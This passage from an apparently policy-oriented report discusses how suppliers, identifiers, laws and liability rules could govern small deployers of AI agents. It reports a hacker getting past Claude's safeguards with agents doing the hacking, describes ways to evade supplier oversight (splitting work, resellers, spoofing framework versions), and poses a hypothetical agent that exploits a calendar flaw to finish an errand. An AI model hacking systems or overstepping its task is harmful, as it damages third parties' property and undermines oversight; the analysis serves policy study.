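A case from June 2026 shows why stopping malicious users takes different measures. *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* (Kashif, 2026) reports that an amateur used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex to get data from at least 14 companies, and that he tried but failed to steal $4 million in cryptocurrency. His instructions were vague and full of typos, and the agents did nearly all the work. He got past the safeguards of Claude Opus, which was not Anthropic's strongest model, fairly easily. The investigation began when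 the owner of a hacked server contacted a security research group, which obtained the record of the hacker's instructions.

Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, adds that the hacker left serious flaws in his own work. The researchers identified him because he had asked the same agent to edit his CV. A lack of skill would once have kept someone like him from doing much damage, but it no longer does, so suppliers can't assume that only experts are dangerous.

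A model that asked for approval before each step wouldn't have helped, because he would have approved. Refusals, bans and identity checks are the relevant measures against him. In the treasurer's case, a clear question before the email goes out would probably prevent the harm, while an identity check would not.

### Limits on agent frameworks

A supplier could also set conditions for the frameworks that connect to its models. It might refuse requests from versions of OpenClaw with a known takeover flaw, or require the framework to ask for approval before spending money. This would reach many careless deployers through one piece of software, and most of them would install the update. But because OpenClaw is open source, a determined person could change the code to falsely report a newer version or a stricter setting.

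Model suppliers also sell their own agents, so a supplier that blocks an independent framework for safety reasons also removes a competitor. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether safety or competition mattered more. They could judge this more easily if the supplier published its conditions and applied them equally to its own agent. Nobody appears to have measured whether restrictions on frameworks reduce accidents.

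### Identifiers for agents

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running copy of an AI system an ID, somewhat like an aircraft's tail number, to help strangers find out who runs an agent. The ID would contain a unique identifier and details such as the system's safety certificates, any earlier incidents, or the company that runs it. Access to these details could vary, so that a website might receive the certificates while only the authorities could see the user's name.

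An ordinary account identifies an agent on only one service, so it can't show that the same agent is using another. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes a local identifier, which works within one organisation's systems, from a global one, which works anywhere on the internet. With a global identifier, GitHub and a blogging company could tell that the same agent was using both services. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests linking each action to the agent's user, developer and deployer, so that a victim or an investigator would know whom to contact.

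IDs could also make it possible to stop one agent without blocking others that use the same model. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) discusses the problem of an agent dividing a task among several helpers. Each helper's request may look harmless, but if its ID links to the original agent, an investigator can connect the requests.

A recipient can trust an ID only if nobody has altered it in transit, its claimed issuer really created it, and it belongs to the agent that presents it. Chan and colleagues think existing technology, such as digital signatures, could provide much of this assurance. But attackers could steal IDs, or use them to target specific agents and the people who run them.

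IDs are hardest to require for self-run agents. A company that provides finished agents can attach an ID to everything those agents send, but an OpenClaw deployer controls the software that would attach it. Websites could give deployers a reason to use IDs. Chan and colleagues suggest that services handling payments could limit how many transactions an agent without an ID may make. Agents with an ID could skip CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Secure web connections spread in a similar way, without a central authority to enforce them, because browsers and search engines favoured sites that had them.

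Chan and colleagues recommend only limited trials of agent IDs and would still let agents without one use services. That seems sensible, since no published trial appears to have tested whether IDs reduce harm. Like drones' Remote ID, agent IDs would help only if somebody acted on them.

### Ways around the supplier

A deployer can divide an agent's work among several suppliers, as MJ Rathbun's deployer did, so that none of them sees all of it. Many careless deployers probably do this without meaning to hide anything, for example by using a cheap model for routine jobs and an expensive one for difficult ones. Suppliers could compare records, and Anthropic already shares information about malicious operations with other companies and the authorities in some cases. Sharing ordinary users' conversations would be much more intrusive, and hard to justify to prevent a few misdirected emails.

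Open-weight models weaken suppliers' control further because nobody can withdraw them once they are released. On common benchmarks, the best of them are about 3 to 12 months behind the strongest closed models, depending on the ability. Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the gym case, came out in February 2026. By that estimate, an open-weight model of similar ability would appear between May 2026 and February 2027. Cheaper models are also becoming more dangerous when misused, and Johnson (2026) reports in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* that researchers are increasingly worried about their hacking ability.

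There seems to be no published figure for how many small deployers use open-weight models. The largest of these models need more memory than an ordinary home computer has, so many people rent access to them from a hosting company. That company can monitor requests and close accounts, as any other supplier can.

Developers lose control of an open-weight model once they release it, but this matters less for careless deployers than for malicious ones. If a developer trains the model to ask before deleting files, the downloaded copies keep that training. A malicious deployer may remove it, but a careless one has no reason to. The developer's main difficulty is with faults it discovers after release, because it can publish a corrected model but can't make anyone switch to it.

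People can also buy access to closed models from unauthorised resellers of APIs, the connections through which programs send requests to a model. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks that used AI agents. It said the attacks were cheap largely because they combined freely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

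When access is resold, the supplier sees the reseller's account, not the person using it. An identity check then identifies the wrong person, and a ban only sends the reseller's customers to another account. Some of those customers may be hobbyists looking for a lower price. If their requests pass through the reseller's computers, the reseller may be able to read everything their agents send to the model, including their private email.

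The NCSC's warning concerns malicious attackers and does not give the share that relied on resellers. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes attackers in many sectors automating more of their work. Even so, the agency found that the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness, as the title of its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) indicates, and that ordinary security measures would have prevented nearly all of them. So far, the attacks have also been easy to notice. Potential victims can fix these weaknesses whatever model the attacker uses, and the same fixes would stop some careless agents, as in the case of the gym's booking system.

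### Privacy, hobbyists and power

The more closely suppliers monitor use, the more private information they read. A personal agent sends emails, calendars and files to its supplier, and many of these contain information about people who never agreed to share it. An automatic check that keeps nothing is much less intrusive than one that stores conversations for employees to read. But an investigator may later need those records, so a supplier can't maximise both privacy and accountability.

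Strict checks also exclude some harmless people. A teenager without an identity document, or an amateur security researcher with no employer to vouch for them, may struggle to pass verification. 凤凰网 describes complaints from Chinese developers who had built their work around Claude and lost access when Anthropic closed their accounts. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in mainland China, so some of them had probably broken its location rules without doing anything dangerous.

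The supplier's financial interests may lead it to enforce its rules too little or too much. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and warned investors that stricter enforcement could slow its growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). A company in this position may hesitate to act against a large customer. But it loses very little by wrongly banning a hobbyist, whose subscription may be worth less than the employee time needed to review the appeal.

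Suppliers can train a model to ask the deployer before it does something that affects a stranger. This requires no identity document or stored conversations, and the deployer still makes the decision. Bans and identity checks are more intrusive, so suppliers should use them mainly for deliberate misuse and for people who ignore repeated warnings, and should offer an appeal that a human reads.

A supplier could temporarily restrict an agent, which is a stronger step than asking the deployer a question but weaker than a ban. If an agent started emailing hundreds of strangers, for example, the supplier could refuse further requests to send email until the deployer had read an explanation and confirmed what the agent should do. The Dutch internet provider's quarantine worked similarly, and it got more owners to clean up their devices than emailing them did. Suppliers could test this on agents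 by randomly assigning flagged accounts to a warning or a temporary restriction, then comparing how many in each group caused further complaints.

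## What the law asks of small deployers

Laws written for AI place most of their duties on companies that train the largest models and on organisations that use AI for important decisions, such as whom to hire. Few of these laws require a small deployer to do anything, so a model supplier that restricts a careless deployer's agent is enforcing its own rules. A stranger harmed by a hobbyist's agent usually has to rely on much older law, such as negligence.

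### Europe exempts personal use

The EU's AI Act defines a deployer as any person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except "in the course of a personal non-professional activity" (European Commission, *Article 3*). Another clause frees individuals from deployers' obligations when their use is purely personal (Eduverse, *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*). Lawmakers exempted personal use even though they knew that an AI system could affect people other than its deployer, which they mention in Recital 13 (European Commission, *Recital 13*).

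The exemption means people don't have to justify how they organise their own calendars. It suits agents less well, because an unpaid hobbyist's agent may have as much reach as a small firm's.

A sports club's treasurer is a borderline case. He is an unpaid volunteer, but he acts for the club, and a club can be a deployer. Even if the club is one, it would have few duties under the Act, because the main duties for deployers apply only to high-risk systems, and chasing unpaid fees isn't a high-risk use. If the agent emailed every member a list of who owed what, the club would face a greater risk under data protection law, which applies whether a person or an agent sends the email.

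High-risk uses include sorting job applications, scoring people for credit and marking exams. The law firm Freshfields explains that professional deployers of such a system must monitor how it works and take suitable technical and organisational measures. They must also follow the provider's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight and keep logs for at least six months.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). A three-person recruitment firm whose agent ranks applicants therefore has until December 2027 to prepare, while a translator who uses the same agent to sort her own invoices will have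 no such duties.

The exemption for personal use covers only deployers. Someone who builds an AI system and offers it to others under their own name can count as a provider, even if they charge nothing. A hobbyist who shares a ready-made agent for screening tenants could in principle take on a provider's much heavier duties without realising it.

### State laws in America

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't cover small deployers, however badly they run an agent, because small deployers haven't trained a model. SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The RAISE Act uses similar thresholds. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging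 consensus on this kind of law, built around safety frameworks for frontier models.

Colorado puts most of its AI duties on deployers. Its first AI law, passed in 2024, required them to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems, but it excused many businesses with fewer than 50 employees from the most burdensome paperwork. The law never took effect. The legislature delayed it, the AI company xAI challenged it in court, and on 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

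The Colorado General Assembly's replacement law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, has no exemption for small businesses, as the law firm Alston & Bird points out, but it drops the requirements for risk-management programmes and impact assessments for everyone. It defines a deployer as anyone doing business in the state who uses automated technology to influence a "consequential decision" about a person, which means a decision about education, jobs, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential government services.

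A landlord with three flats would probably come under this law if her agent ranked the applicants. She would have to tell applicants that she used such technology, and explain its part in any rejection within 30 days. She would also have to offer rejected applicants a review by a trained human where commercially reasonable, and keep records for three years. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, and must usually allow 60 days to correct a violation.

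This is the clearest example of an AI law that applies to small deployers, but it deals with unfair decisions rather than accidents. It excludes routine scheduling and other low-stakes work, so it wouldn't cover the treasurer's email or a deleted inbox.

### Proposals before Congress

Three proposals for regulating frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026, and none had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None would override stronger state laws.

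| Proposal | Main difference from the others | Effect on small deployers |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | No direct duties |
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | No direct duties, though new models may arrive later |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, and developers are liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties | No direct duties, but their victims could have a developer to sue |

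An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, also focused on large developers. Its threshold was $500 million in annual revenue, according to ArcaMax. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) noted that the draft left most deployers outside its direct scope.

The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act could matter most to somebody harmed by a small deployer's agent. Its effect would depend largely on whose intentions count. If an agent hacks a website to complete an ordinary errand, neither the developer nor the deployer intended the hack. But if the deployer told the agent to stop asking questions and do whatever was necessary, the developer could argue that the deployer had invited it.

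*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes civil penalties and incident reporting for frontier laboratories, but no duties for people who run agents at home. The bill, sponsored by two Democrats and one Republican, is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

A separate bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy comes closer to covering small deployers. It would make people who run AI agents, as well as developers, criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). The bill could therefore apply to a hobbyist whose agent broke into a booking system, but it wouldn't help someone whose private details an agent emailed to the wrong people.

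Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's support for new regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. The administration prefers to rely on lawsuits under existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that legal experts doubt existing law is adequate. It isn't clear whether the company that built the model or the business that used it is to blame for an agent's actions.

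Senator Mark Warner has suggested a federal registry of trusted agents that would have to act in their users' interests, much as a financial adviser must (CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*). As with agent IDs, a company's ready-made agents would be much easier to register than agents people run themselves. An agent that acts in its user's interests can also harm other people.

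### Official action on OpenClaw

Governments have acted against OpenClaw mainly to protect their own computers. In March 2026 Sun Dong, Hong Kong's technology secretary, announced that government departments must not install it on machines connected to government networks. AgentRisk's *AI Agent Incident Database* (2026) reports this and quotes Sun directly, but it describes itself as built by agents, so its summaries need some caution. Hong Kong's computer emergency centre had warned on 12 March about malware, risky add-ons and a serious flaw in the software. Authorities in mainland China also restricted OpenClaw in state bodies. After the gym accident, Australia's cyber security agency instead advised people to keep agents to low-risk tasks.

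These bans resemble an employer's rules for office computers, so a civil servant in Hong Kong can still go home and run an agent with access to the neighbourhood association's mailbox. But a deployer who ignored a public warning will find it harder to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

### A $2 million claim against a hobbyist

Suppose an American who cooks for a supper club asks his OpenClaw agent to get him an early collection slot at a seafood wholesaler. Every slot is taken, so the agent uses a flaw in the wholesaler's online calendar to move other entries and make room. One of them is the cold store's weekly defrost, which staff normally stop by hand. The defrost now starts on Friday night, when nobody is there to stop it, and $2 million of frozen fish spoils.

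A prosecutor would struggle to convict the cook of hacking. Stanciuc explains that the main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, and "no one could be liable under current law". That could happen, but a negligence claim doesn't require intent, so the wholesaler has a better chance of winning one.

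**What the wholesaler must prove.** A negligence claim has four parts: the cook owed the wholesaler a duty of care, he failed to take reasonable care, his failure caused the harm, and the law compensates that kind of harm. The duty is fairly easy to establish, since people must generally take reasonable care not to damage other people's property. The last part is easy because spoiled fish is damaged property. If the agent had only cost the wholesaler a weekend's sales, many courts would have rejected the claim, because negligence law rarely compensates strangers for purely financial losses.

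Whether the cook took reasonable care is harder to decide. American judges sometimes use the Hand formula, from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A person is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the chance of the accident without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose the cook could have made his agent ask before changing anybody else's records, that answering its questions would have taken $50 worth of his time a year, and that this would certainly have prevented the accident. If the yearly chance of the accident was 1 in 10,000, the precaution would have saved $200 a year on average, so he was negligent to skip it. If the chance was 1 in 100,000, it would have saved only $20, and he wasn't. The two sides are equal at 1 in 40,000.

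Nobody knows the true chance of harm, so a jury would have to decide for itself what was reasonable, with help from expert witnesses and official warnings.

Being a beginner wouldn't excuse the cook. In *Vaughan v Menlove*, an English case of 1837, neighbours warned a farmer that his haystack might catch fire, and he said he would "chance it". The fire destroyed two of a neighbour's cottages. The court held the farmer to the standard of an ordinary prudent person, not his own best judgment. The cook has a better argument if he kept OpenClaw's default settings, since many sensible people do the same, but a court can still decide that a common practice is careless.

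The wholesaler must also show that the missing precaution would have prevented the loss. If the agent had asked, "May I move three calendar entries to free a slot?", the cook might well have said yes, and the fish would have spoiled anyway. A vague request for approval could therefore give the wholesaler less protection and also weaken its legal case.

The wholesaler was careless too, because it left a flaw in its calendar and had no alarm on its cold store. If a jury put 40% of the blame on the wholesaler, most American states would reduce the award to $1.2 million. In many of them the wholesaler would get nothing if it was mostly to blame.

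Under strict liability, a wholesaler suing a cook over spoiled fish would have to prove that the cook's AI agent caused the spoilage, but not that the cook was careless. Courts already apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. Without a new law, they probably wouldn't apply it to a calendar assistant.

Strict liability would spare the jury from estimating a probability that nobody knows. It would also give deployers a reason to think about how many agents they run. Ten agents may cause ten times as many unavoidable accidents as one, and a careful deployer would owe nothing for them under negligence but would pay for all of them under strict liability. The objection is that a person who took every sensible precaution could still lose their house over a fault in someone else's model.

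### When the hobbyist can't pay

Neither rule helps the wholesaler much if the cook has only $20,000. Even if it wins the full $2 million, it can collect at most 1% of its loss from him. A lawyer working for a third of the proceeds would earn less than $7,000, so few would take the case. The cook might also erase the debt in bankruptcy. His home insurance might pay something, but these policies often cover only a few hundred thousand dollars and may exclude this kind of accident.

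The cook also has less reason to be careful because he has little money and can't lose more than he has. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. If the chance of an accident is 1 in 10,000, skipping the $50 precaution costs other people an average of $200 a year but him only $2.

The wholesaler may not find him, because its records might show only the address of a rented machine. It could sue an unnamed defendant and ask a court to make the hosting company identify its customer, but this fails if the customer gave a false name. The model supplier may also have deleted its records by then. The table excludes legal fees and assumes the wholesaler wins whenever it finds him.

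| The cook's position | Average amount the wholesaler recovers | Yearly chance of an accident above which the $50 precaution saves him money |
|---|---|---|
| Can pay everything, certain to be found | $2,000,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Has $20,000, certain to be found | $20,000 | 1 in 400 |
| Has $20,000, one-in-four chance of being found | $5,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Can't be found | Nothing | Never |

If the deployer can't be found, moving from negligence to strict liability doesn't help the wholesaler get compensation. Lawmakers who want the wholesaler compensated therefore have to find somebody else to pay.

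### Who else could pay

**Compulsory insurance.** Most drivers must carry insurance because few could pay for a serious crash. If a million deployers each had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a $2 million accident, insurers would need about $200 a year from each of them, plus their own costs. They could charge less to deployers who used a sandbox and required approvals, which would restore some of the missing incentive to be careful. Many countries also have a fund, paid for by insured drivers, that compensates victims of drivers who can't be traced. A similar fund could pay the wholesaler even if the cook was never found.

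An insurance requirement is hard to enforce, though. Police can check a car's number plate, but an agent on a home computer has no equivalent, and even among drone owners, many have not registered. Model suppliers could collect the premium with the subscription, but not from people who run open-weight models on their own machines.

Insurers also depend on accidents happening independently, but agents that share a model can all fail at once. If a fault in a popular model did $2,000 of damage through each of the million deployers, the claims would total $2 billion, or ten years of premiums. Insurers would probably exclude such faults or limit what they paid, leaving victims without full cover in the accident that did the most harm.

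**Liability for the developer.** Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. A large developer could pay for the fish, and the wholesaler wouldn't need to find the cook if it could show which model his agent used.

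The developer would also have a strong incentive to prevent the next accident. On the same invented figures, a million deployers would have 100 accidents a year, costing $200 million. A change to the model that halved the number of accidents would save the developer $100 million a year, but it would save each hobbyist with $20,000 only about one dollar.

But the developer can't see or control everything the deployer does. The cook may have given his agent far too much access, and if the developer pays for the harm, he has even less reason to be careful. The developer would also raise prices for careful customers, or stop serving hobbyists. Making the developer pay is even harder with open-weight models, because their developers may be in another country.

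Courts could divide the blame, as Colorado's new law provides for some discrimination claims. Suppose a jury put 70% of the blame on the developer and 30% on the cook. If each paid only their own share, the wholesaler would get $1.4 million from the developer and at most $20,000 from the cook. If each were liable for the whole sum, the wholesaler could collect the full $2 million from the developer, which could then try to recover the cook's share from him. The second rule protects the wholesaler much better, but it makes the developer pay for the cook's carelessness as well as its own.

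**Liability for the framework's maker.** OpenClaw's maintainers chose to leave the sandbox off and to let the agent run commands without asking, so it is reasonable to argue that they should share the cost. Open-source licences usually disclaim liability, but the wholesaler never agreed to such a licence.

However, the maintainers give the software away and may be no more able than the cook to pay a $2 million claim. Volunteers might stop publishing under their own names, which would slow security fixes and make the next unsafe default harder to trace. From 9 December 2026, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective software, but it addresses this objection by exempting free, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so it wouldn't help a wholesaler.

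A narrower rule could apply to companies that host OpenClaw for a fee or sell it ready-installed. These companies have revenue, know who their customers are, and can switch on the sandbox before the customer sees the settings page. The rule would not cover the cook if he had installed the free version himself.
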